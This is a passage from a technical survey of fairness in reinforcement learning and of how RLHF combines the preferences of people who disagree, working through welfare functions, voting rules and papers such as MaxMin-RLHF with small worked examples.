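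A reward function works less well when fairness requires a coin toss. The expected reward of tossing a coin for the kidney is the average of the rewards for its two outcomes, so the toss can be optimal only if both outcomes are equally good, which here means giving the two patients equal weights. But then always giving the kidney to A is also optimal, and so is a draw that gives A a 99% chance. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to choose the fair policy, and an algorithm that considers only deterministic policies will never find it.

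The same tie occurs whenever the fair policy has to mix policies that give people different expected returns. A mixture's weighted sum is an average of its policies' weighted sums, so it can be the highest possible only if every policy in the mixture has that same sum. In the health programme, for example, the designer could drop the guarantee and add 3.5 times the rural benefit to the reward. Plans Q and R would then both score 27, and the agent would have no reason to split its time equally between them.

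The right weights also depend on the case. If the kidney is worth 1.5 to A and 1 to B, an even draw maximizes the product of their expected utilities. A weighted sum makes this draw optimal only if B's weight is 1.5 times A's. If the kidney is worth 2 to A instead, B's weight must be twice A's. So the designer must already know a good deal about the fair solution to choose a reward under which it is optimal.

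Moreover, the reply covers only ex ante measures. Suppose the drug is worth 0.4 to each patient. The expected minimum ranks the drug above the kidney toss. But if the weights add up to 1, the drug scores 0.4 and giving the kidney to the patient with the higher weight scores at least 0.5, so no weights make the drug optimal. The same is true if the hospital uses the ex ante minimum but forbids random choice. That rule may be reasonable in some cases, since Roijers and colleagues suggest that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

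A designer can avoid fixed weights by changing the reward during training. The algorithm calculates each person's expected return under its current mixture of policies, gives more weight to people with lower returns, trains a new policy with those weights, and adds it to the mixture. Suppose W is the sum of the square roots of the patients' expected utilities, and the current mixture gives A the kidney 90% of the time and B the other 10%. A small gain for B increases W three times as much as the same gain for A, so B's weight is three times A's. The next policy gives the kidney to B, and adding some of it to the mixture makes the chances more equal. With suitable step sizes, the mixture approaches a 50% chance for each patient.

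This method is a good answer to the claim that reinforcement learning cannot produce fair chances. Every reward it uses is an ordinary Markov reward, and standard methods can train each policy. But the welfare function determines how the rewards change, so no single reward expresses the goal. Each policy is also unfair on its own, because it always gives the kidney to the same patient. The equal chances come from the mixture, so a developer who keeps only the last policy will lose them.

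## Training agents to treat several stakeholders fairly

Developers can train a single agent to be fair instead of mixing unfair policies. Since 2020, researchers have adapted standard training methods to do this. The first methods optimised fair chances. Later ones addressed fair outcomes and fairness throughout a run. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added guarantees for large numbers of groups and ways to compare policies before choosing one.

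### Learning fair chances

In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) trained agents to maximise the generalised Gini function, which gives more weight to people who are worse off. They applied it to expected returns, so it measures how fair people's chances are. In their experiments, each person's weight was half that of the next worse-off person. With two people the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so expected returns of 4 and 4 score 4, while 9 and 1 score about 3.7. If two patients need the only kidney, giving it to one of them scores 1/3 and tossing a coin for it scores 1/2.

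Siddique and colleagues prove that an agent needs no memory to reach the highest score, provided it can choose at random. They train such an agent in four steps:

1. Estimate each person's expected return from the start of a run.
2. Sort the people and give the largest weight to the one with the lowest estimate.
3. Adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions to increase the weighted sum.
4. Repeat, changing the weights whenever the order changes.

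The weights change during training, as in the mixture method, but the result is a single randomised policy. Siddique and colleagues added these steps to two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly. They also adapted a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future return of each action and takes the best one. Their version estimates a list of returns for each action and takes the action whose list has the highest Gini score. Because it always picks one action, it cannot learn to choose at random. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that it also optimises the average of the Gini scores instead of the Gini score of the average returns, which makes it closer to an ex post method than they intended.

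They tested the algorithms in three simulations: a conservation programme for sea otters and the abalone they eat, traffic lights at a junction of four roads, and a data centre that divides bandwidth among 16 hosts. The fair versions had higher Gini scores than the originals and spread returns more evenly, though the average return was usually lower. In the conservation test, which covered ten simulated years, they also raised the density of whichever species was doing worse. The adapted DQN did well in that test, but in the traffic simulation it fell behind the algorithms that can randomise, possibly because fairness among the roads required some randomness.

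*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) uses very small examples to explain why familiar training methods can fail. Suppose an agent gives a reward of 1 to either A or B at every step, and the aim is to maximise the lower of their expected returns. Policy iteration, one such method, chooses the best next action assuming that the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. If the current policy always favours A, the best next action favours B, so the method switches to a policy that always favours B. In the next round it switches back. If the discount factor is at least one half, it keeps switching forever and never finds the even split.

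Letting each person control the agent in turn while it explores may also not be enough. A third action that gives both people 2/3 is better than any mixture of the other two, but neither person would choose it for themselves, so the agent may rarely try it. Cousins and colleagues prove that an agent can still learn nearly optimal fair policies with limited exploration, even if the welfare function changes during learning.

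### Learning fair outcomes

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) object to calling a policy fair if every run leaves someone with nothing, as the coin toss for the kidney does. They maximise expected Nash welfare, where Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns people actually receive in a run.

This goal is much harder to optimize than the Nash welfare of expected returns, for which an efficient algorithm exists. It is hard even when nothing is random. Suppose items arrive in a known order and an agent gives each one to one of several people. Finding the policy with the highest Nash welfare is then the same problem as finding the best division of indivisible goods. That problem is APX-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case.

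The agent also needs memory, as with the doughnuts. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n people, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent must then give 1 to everyone except one person of its choice. If it leaves out the person who already has a reward, everyone ends up with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. Otherwise someone ends up with nothing and the Nash welfare is 0. An agent that ignores past rewards leaves out the right person with probability 1/n, so its expected Nash welfare is 1/n, or 0.1 for ten people.

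The ex ante measure does not detect this failure. If the forgetful agent chooses at random whom to leave out, each person's expected return is 1/n from the first stage and (n − 1)/n from the second, for a total of 1. The agent therefore gets a perfect score for fair chances, although with ten people it leaves someone with nothing in nine runs out of ten. This is why Siddique and colleagues did not need memory but Fan and colleagues did.

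Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of what each person has received. For each possible action, it adds each person's estimated future returns to their total, then takes the action whose resulting totals give the highest welfare. After each step it updates the estimates, assuming that from the next situation onwards it will choose whatever gives the highest welfare from future returns alone.

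Because the last step ignores the past, the estimates can reflect future actions that the agent will not take. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. The action rule also adds past returns to average future ones, so it ranks the gamble that saves both kidney patients or neither no higher than the coin toss. Yet the expected Nash welfare is 0.5 for the gamble and 0 for the toss. The algorithm is therefore better at correcting existing inequalities than at avoiding the risk of new ones.

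Welfare Q-Learning still did well in two simulations, with results averaged over 50 runs of each. In the first, a taxi served several routes, each with its own reward. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. Optimizing the best weighted sum of the rewards gave the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because the taxi kept to the easiest routes. A policy that served each route in turn came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but only after a search found the best switching interval, 227 steps.

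In the second simulation, an agent collected gold, gems and swords that appeared at random. Taking turns worked less well here because an agent devoted to one resource walks past the others. As in Cousins and colleagues' example, a fair policy may need to do things that none of the individually best policies would do.

### Fairness during a run

A plan can be unfair along the way even if the final totals are equal. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each. Each country gets 40,000 under either plan, but under the first, B has no vaccines for the first two months.

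| Monthly shipments | Lower of the two totals after each month (thousands) | Sum of the lower totals | A's lead over the average, added up over the months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0, 0, 20, 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A, B, B, A | 0, 20, 20, 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Half to each | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 | 0 |

All three plans are equally fair if judged by the final count. Adding up the lower totals favours the equal shipments. If one country's lead can compensate for the other's earlier lead, the second and third plans are equally fair. This last approach is hard to accept for vaccines, because a later advantage does not help people who have already died.

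Alamdari and colleagues describe all such choices with a three-part fairness scheme. A status function records how well each person is doing after any history. A filter selects when to judge fairness, such as at the end of each month or after every million vaccines. An aggregation function combines the selected records into one score. A policy's score is the average of this score over its possible histories, so these schemes measure fairness ex post, although they can cover more than the final outcome.

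If the score is a sum of welfare values at different moments, an agent can get each value as an ordinary reward, provided its memory stores the total each person has received so far. This avoids the main weakness of Welfare Q-Learning, because the agent learns what its future actions will be worth given what people already have. However, it has to learn what to do for every combination of totals.

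Their algorithm, FairQCM, speeds this up by reusing experience. Suppose A has two doughnuts, B has none, and the agent gives one to B. The algorithm can calculate what reward the same action would have earned if A had started with none and B with two, or if each had started with one. It learns from these imagined cases as well as the real one. This works because the totals affect only the fairness score, not how the world responds to an action. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the basic version converges to the optimal policy if it tries every action in every situation often enough and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

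They tested a deep-learning version in a shop that bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers. Each customer is at the counter 80% of the time, and giving a doughnut to someone who is absent wastes it. The algorithm, FairQCM, learned from up to 32 imagined cases for each real one. It reached higher Nash welfare than both agents with the same totals in memory but no imagined cases and a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. In a second test, a bank lent to two groups with different credit scores and had to make a 10% profit. All the methods met the profit target, but FairQCM kept the numbers of loans to the two groups closest over time.

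These problems are small, with five customers and four borrowers, but the need for memory also arises in practice. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

### Guarantees for large numbers of groups

The earlier methods keep a separate return for each person or group. This becomes impractical when groups overlap. A policy can treat men and women equally, and rich and poor people equally, but still treat poor women badly. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are more than a million combinations to protect.

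*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees each group a minimum expected reward without checking the groups one by one. The method is a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator searches for the group furthest below the minimum and increases the weight on its reward. The learner then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the new weights. The two repeat these steps many times, each responding to the average of the other's past choices. The method returns a mixture of all the learner's policies.

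In the experiment, an agent moved around a network whose points were divided into three groups by number of connections. Each step at a point earned 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for its group. Without a guarantee, the best policy was to go to a point in the best-connected group and stay there, for an average reward of up to 0.3. Eaton and colleagues required an average of at least 0.04 for every group, and the mixture met this requirement after a few rounds.

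The minimum is harder to meet than it looks, because time spent on one group earns no reward for the others. Even if the agent lost no time moving, an average reward of 0.04 for the first group would take 40% of the steps, and the same average for the second would take another 20%. That leaves at most 40% for the third group, so the total average reward cannot exceed 0.2. If all three groups received equal rewards, each would average at most about 0.055.

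This is an ex ante guarantee, so an individual policy in the mixture may serve one group very badly while other policies make up for it. Eaton and colleagues suggest a fix that penalises every shortfall but gives no credit for exceeding the minimum, so each policy must meet the guarantee by itself. The guarantee still covers only a policy's average reward, so a group can do badly in a particular run.

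### Comparing trade-offs before choosing a policy

All these methods require someone to choose a welfare function or a minimum before training. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan et al., 2025) argues that people often cannot say how much performance they would give up for fairness until they see the options. Its framework keeps performance and several measures of fairness, such as the difference between the hiring rates of men and women, as separate rewards. It records each decision, whom it affected and any evidence of whether the decision was correct, then calculates fairness over a recent period. The agent learns many policies at once, and stakeholders choose among them afterwards.

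Cimpean and colleagues tested FAReL on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs of 500,000 steps for each. In one, an agent built a team of 100 employees from a stream of Belgian job applicants. In the other, it decided which credit card payments to check for fraud while trying to treat customers from two continents alike. In hiring, treating men and women fairly reduced performance only slightly, and improving one measure of group fairness usually improved the others. In fraud detection, the trade-offs were larger and the measures conflicted more.

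Two of the measures concern individuals. One compares the agent's probabilities of choosing each action for similar people, so it measures chances. The other measures outcomes, by comparing the decision a person received with the decisions for their five most similar neighbours. In both tasks, policies trained on one measure did poorly on the other. This suggests that the choice between chances and outcomes matters in practice, although the measures also differ in whom they compare, which could explain some of the result.

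In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) ask when random decisions give stakeholders better options. A lender approves or rejects applicants according to a score. A deterministic policy approves everyone above a threshold, while a random policy makes approval gradually more likely as the score rises. A social planner judges the expected utilities of different groups, so this approach is also ex ante. An egalitarian planner wants to reduce the differences between groups, and a Rawlsian planner wants to raise the utility of the worst-off group.

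A random choice between two policies averages their expected utilities, so it can achieve combinations of utilities that no deterministic policy provides. It helps only when one of those combinations is better than what the deterministic policies offer. Gupta and colleagues predict that randomizing will help the egalitarian planner when the lender gains much more from approving someone who repays than it loses from approving someone who defaults. For the Rawlsian planner, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

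They tested the prediction on five datasets. The table shows how each kind of policy scored on data not used for training. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the range between poor and ideal combinations of performance and fairness that each kind covers. These policies apply the same rule to every group.

| Dataset | Egalitarian, deterministic | Egalitarian, random | Rawlsian, deterministic | Rawlsian, random |
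|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| German credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Randomness greatly increased the egalitarian planner's options in three datasets but hardly changed the Rawlsian planner's in any. It therefore helped narrow the gaps between groups, but rarely allowed a decision-maker to do more for the worst-off group without a greater sacrifice elsewhere. People who care about equality mainly because it helps the worst-off have little reason to want random decisions in these datasets.

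Separate thresholds for each group helped the egalitarian planner much more. In the synthetic credit data, they raised the score from 0.26 to 0.81 without randomness, and adding randomness raised it only to 0.87. But these thresholds treat people differently because of characteristics such as sex, which the law may forbid. Random decisions are most useful where a decision-maker must apply the same rule to everyone.

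### The period over which fairness is judged

As with the vaccine plans, unequal treatment can look equal under FAReL's measures when they cover a longer period. If a company hires 50 men and then 50 women from equally large pools of applicants, the hiring rates are equal over the whole period but not over either half. Cimpean and colleagues point out that fairness over a long period doesn't guarantee fairness over shorter ones, or vice versa.

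Longer periods improved the group fairness scores in their fraud task. They attribute this to the agent having more time to correct earlier inequalities. However, small samples produce larger differences by chance, so a longer period can improve the score even if the agent treats customers no more fairly.

Measuring harm over a shorter period can also make a policy worse for some people. In the toxic-exposure example from Mertens and colleagues, a day on the most dangerous task gives the most skilled worker a dose of about 17.5, and would give the other two 28 and 56. Harm from a single day's exposure rises most steeply at a dose of about 25, so a daily measure favours leaving the skilled worker on that task. But after 30 days this worker's dose is 525, and monthly harm rises most steeply at around 400. Reducing the monthly dose means exposing someone else to a harmful daily dose. Mertens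 and colleagues propose scoring daily and monthly harm together, since a responsible employer would care about both.

The fair policy also depends on whether the agent counts rewards received before it starts choosing. Suppose A receives a reward of 1 before an agent begins to choose between A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under a formula from Cousins and colleagues, an agent that counts this reward should choose B about 56% of the time, while one that ignores it should choose each person equally often. Deciding how much of the past counts was also a problem for Machina's theory.

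This is another reason an agent that replans partway through a run may abandon a fair plan. Siddique and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the agent maximises welfare from average rewards over an endless run, in environments where it can always get back to the situations that matter. Any head start then becomes negligible. Averaging over an endless run makes planning easier, but it is less helpful to people who need treatment this year.

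### Comparing one person's reward with another's

Most welfare functions need a common scale, which is hard to find even in the conservation test, where the rewards are scaled population densities. If otters have a return of 4 and abalone 6, the Gini function gives the otters more weight because their return is lower. If a developer doubles the scale for otters, their return becomes 8 and the abalone get more weight instead, although no animal's situation has changed.

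Nash welfare avoids part of the problem of how to scale each person's rewards. Multiplying one person's rewards by 50 multiplies the welfare of every policy by the same factor, so the policies keep the same ranking. Fan and colleagues demonstrated this in the resource-gathering test. An agent trained on a weighted sum neglected swords, but when the researchers raised the value of swords to 50, it pursued swords and ignored gems. The agent trained on Nash welfare collected a similar mix in both cases.

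But Nash welfare depends on where each person's scale starts. Totals of 4 and 5 have a product of 20, which is higher than the 16 from totals of 2 and 8. If we add 10 to the first person's total in both cases, the products become 70 and 96, which reverses the order. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as getting nothing, such as receiving no treatment or only the usual treatment.

Ignoring units can also be a disadvantage. If a medicine really is worth 50 times as much to one patient as to another, that difference does not increase the first patient's chance of getting it under Nash welfare. Ignoring the difference is reasonable when the numbers come from arbitrary reward settings, but not when they are good measurements of need.

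Gupta and colleagues make such comparisons explicit by assigning a utility to each decision and result. For German credit, they also tried assigning women a higher utility than men for a loan they repay, and random policies still offered somewhat better trade-offs. Their general conclusions depend more on whether interests conflict than on the exact utilities. But choosing a particular policy requires specific utilities, and the researchers acknowledge that stakeholders may dispute these. They recommend involving stakeholders in the design and checking how the results change under different assumptions.

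## How preference training weighs people who disagree

Developers of language models rarely know how much an answer is worth to each reader. They usually ask people an easier question, which of two answers they prefer, and use the replies to build a reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, but few developers deliberately choose the rule for combining them.

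### From many comparisons to one reward

RLHF starts with a model that can already write fluent answers, and then has three steps:

1. People see pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers have a higher expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

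The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If answer X is worth u(X) to someone and answer Y is worth u(Y), that person prefers X with probability

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(X) − u(Y)))).

Someone who prefers X by 2 units therefore chooses it about 88% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 4 units chooses it about 98% of the time.

The second step treats all the choices as if they came from one person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical" user, whose utilities best explain the whole dataset but may not match those of anyone in it.

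Suppose 60% of users prefer X by 2 units and 40% prefer Y by 4. In a large random sample, the share of comparisons that favour X is

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.54.

The reward model then scores X about 0.14 higher than Y, and a policy that maximises the expected score always gives X. But Y is worth more to users on average: if each group's worse answer counts as 0, X has an average utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and Y has 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Pooling the comparisons therefore does not even recover the sum that Harsanyi's theorem supports when everyone has equal weight.

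The two results differ because RLHF averages choice probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 no matter how strong a preference is. Even if the smaller group preferred Y by 100 units, X would still win about 53% of the comparisons.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the data would look exactly the same if every user preferred X by 0.14 units, and in that case X really would be better on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed method of learning from them can always rank answers by average utility.

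The units measure how consistently people choose, which isn't always how much they care. Someone may choose British spelling every time but hardly mind seeing the American version.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With two answers, RLHF favours whichever wins more comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are three or more, the reward model's scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average probability of beating the others. This holds if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared and the reward model can give each answer any score.

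For example, suppose we add a third answer, Z, and people now always choose the answer they prefer. The 60% rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers X to each of the other answers, but Y has the highest Borda count because nobody prefers Z to Y. If the developer removed Z from the comparisons, X would win, even though nobody had changed their mind about X or Y. The outcome depends partly on which other answers are in the data.

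It also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer Z to Y, the average for Y would fall to 40% and X would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that RLHF shares this weakness of the Borda count, so annotators may be able to influence the model by misreporting their preferences.

A Borda count can also be read as the average percentile at which people rank an answer among all the possible ones. An answer gains a lot by moving from the middle of someone's list to near the top, but an answer already at the top gains nothing if that person likes it far more than the next one. Very strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

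Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

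As Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, limiting the weight of strong preferences can be desirable, because otherwise a few fanatics could control the answers. They also find that RLHF generally ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because people disagree much more about the grant's importance than about most advice.

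Developers can at least look for such disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves, rather than from something missing from the data, such as who made the comparison. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for comparisons about helpfulness and 0.77 for comparisons about harmlessness, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets. The method can therefore reveal that a dataset contains conflicting standards, even if the comparisons aren't labeled by standard, but it doesn't determine which standard should take priority.

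### When the reward contradicts everyone

A Borda count never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less. Reward models can do so, because they have to judge new answers by features that they share with old ones. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. They prove that for the Bradley-Terry loss and many others (a loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises), the best-fitting reward can violate two requirements:

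- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it has the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some possible reward agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the learned reward ranks the answers in the same way.

Their counterexample uses three answers with two features, which we can call detail and warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
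| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

A majority of users value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the answers P, Q, R. The others dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them R, Q, P. Every pair of answers splits users in the same proportions, so the best compromise puts Q's reward halfway between those of P and R. Q has half of P's detail but all of its warmth, so a weighted sum of the two can do this only if it gives warmth no weight, which leaves the learned reward dependent on detail alone.

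Now suppose the data also include a near-copy of each answer. Adding these copies hardly changes the fitted reward. The copy of R is slightly less detailed and somewhat warmer than R. The majority prefers the copy because it is warmer, and the minority prefers it because it is less detailed. But the reward model scores it below R, so training would discourage a change that everyone wants.

A more flexible reward model may not be enough to fix this. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct similar failures for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their weights. They attribute these failures to disagreement between users, which limits how large the learned weights can be. Within that limit, comparisons that are common or that involve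 very different answers have the most influence on the weights.

This suggests changing the data instead. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimous preferences if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Such a reward can still contradict a majority. Real datasets are unlikely to be so even, but developers have some control over which answers people compare. Both papers prove that failures can occur, but neither shows that they are common.

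Ge and colleagues also propose a replacement, Leximax Copeland subject to PO, which satisfies both requirements. It adapts Copeland's voting rule, which favours answers that win the most head-to-head contests, so that it never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as obvious that a final ranking should agree with both unanimous and majority preferences. Agreement with the majority is the less obvious requirement, because in the 60/40 example it requires X although Y has the higher average utility. A utilitarian should therefore reject majority consistency as a general requirement.

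### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues calculate how badly a training method can do on average utility. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by what the method achieves in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of what was possible. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably choices reflect them. At β = 5, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time.

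Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5 and one answer is worth 1 to about 20% of users and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth nothing to that 20% and 0.1 to everyone else. The first answer has an average utility of about 0.20, and the others have about 0.08. But the few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell from the data which answer is best.

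From cases like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers and each user makes one comparison. This is about 2.5 at β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves exactly this bound.

The guarantee for RLHF is weaker. If training can change the model freely, its distortion is at most the square of the same number, or about 6.4 at β = 5. If the model has to stay close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can be unlimited if the developer selects the two answers in each comparison together instead of independently.

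The exponential case arises when the reward model learns mostly from comparisons with an answer that the language model can hardly ever give. Suppose 97% of users value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z. At β = 5, Y beats Z in 3.6% of their comparisons and X beats Z in 3.2% of theirs, so Y gets a higher reward than X. If the original model almost never answers Z, and training cannot make it do so much more often, RLHF will make the model answer Y nearly every time. Average utility will then be about 0.03, although X would have provided 0.19.

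Pooling therefore does not always favour the majority. In this example, it serves 3% of users at the expense of everyone else. However, the example depends on comparing answers very different from those the model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers match the model's usual ones.

They describe high average utility as a minimal requirement for serving people with diverse preferences. A method that meets this requirement can still treat a small group badly. In the kidney case, for example, maximizing the sum of utilities permits giving the organ to the same patient every time.

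### Aiming at the true average

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a method that aims directly at average utility, and cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify this goal. The paper first shows how RLHF misses the goal. When differences between the features of compared answers follow a normal distribution, RLHF learns a weighted average of users' rewards, and each user's weight depends on the variance of their choices. A user torn between most answers gets a large weight, while one who always makes the same choice gets almost none. In the 60/40 example, the variance is about 0.11 for a user who prefers X and 0.02 for a user who prefers Y.

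The sign estimator replaces the usual loss, which depends on how confidently the reward model predicts each choice, with one that counts only how many choices the model predicts wrongly. Minimizing this loss therefore favors a reward model that agrees with the majority on each pair of answers.

Preference training ranks answers by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for each user who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another user likes it less by the same amount. The majority and the average then always favour the same answer.

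Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated users based on real people, without assuming symmetry. The angle between the learned weights on an answer's features and the true average weights was 63 degrees with standard RLHF and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. Disagreement between the learned reward and the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

This small change brings useful gains, but it does not help in the 60/40 example. The average user there prefers Y by 0.4 units. Compared with this average, 60% of users are 2.4 units more favourable to X and 40% are 3.6 units less favourable. Because the disagreement is lopsided, X wins most comparisons, and the sign estimator chooses it too. A small group with an unusually strong need, such as students who depend on a grant, produces this kind of disagreement.

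Harsanyi's theorem also supports the goal less than it might seem to, because it leaves open how to compare one person's units of utility with another's. Averaging Bradley-Terry utilities gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, and this needs a separate justification.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) maximises the expected reward of the worst-off group rather than the average. The method first sorts users into groups by assigning each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, retraining each model on the users assigned to it, and repeating until the groups stabilise. It then finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, trains the language model to increase that group's reward, and checks again which group is lowest.

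In the 60/40 example, suppose each group gets a utility of 0 from the answer it likes less, and the model answers X with probability p. The larger group's expected utility is then 2p and the smaller group's is 4(1 − p). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal. This happens at p = 2/3, where each group's expected utility is 4/3. Always answering X or always answering Y would leave one group with 0.

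This measure is ex ante because it takes the minimum of the groups' expectations. Ex post, one group always gets its worse answer, so the expected minimum is 0 under every policy. As with the coin toss for a kidney, no single reward function gives the lottery a higher expected reward than every fixed answer.

The other common approach, according to *MPO* (2025), is to give each group's reward a fixed weight. This approach cannot select this lottery either. X is best if the larger group's weight is above two-thirds, and Y is best if it is below. At exactly two-thirds, all policies are equally good.

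The result also depends on what counts as zero. Comparisons reveal only differences between answers, so the data leave this open.

| What counts as 0 for each group | Best probability of answering X |
|---|---|
| Its worse answer | 2/3 |
| A coin toss between the two answers | 1/2 |
| Its better answer | 1/3 |

Measuring gains from the worse answer makes the model favour X, while measuring losses from the better answer makes it favour Y. Neither baseline is obviously right, and "worst-off" has no definite meaning until someone chooses one.

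The method also ignores the size of each group. When the worse answer counts as 0, the policy would still answer Y a third of the time even if only 1% of users preferred it. This protects small minorities, but it could require large sacrifices from everyone else.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF serves a group worse the smaller the group is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's. They demonstrate this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the data, 80% of the users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and concise ones.

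They also tested a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 71.6% and 42%, so the reward model's predictions for the smaller group were worse than random guessing.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The first number is for the group that was larger in the uneven data.

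| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for the smaller group than a single reward learned from uneven data. But it seems to have learned its groups from equal numbers of users, so the middle column may be the fairer comparison. Its advantage for the second group in that column is only 2 to 8 points, which could be due to chance with 50 test questions.

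In all three pairs, MaxMin-RLHF improved on the original model for both groups. This is impossible with X and Y, because any gain for one group is a loss for the other. The experiments therefore show that a single reward can neglect a minority unnecessarily, but they show less about what a majority would have to give up in a real conflict.

### Losses that imitate other votes

Other researchers keep a single reward but change the voting rule behind it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) designs losses that imitate two rules that depend more on majorities. Copeland's rule scores each answer by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. In the example with Z, both rules put X first, whereas the Borda count put Y first.

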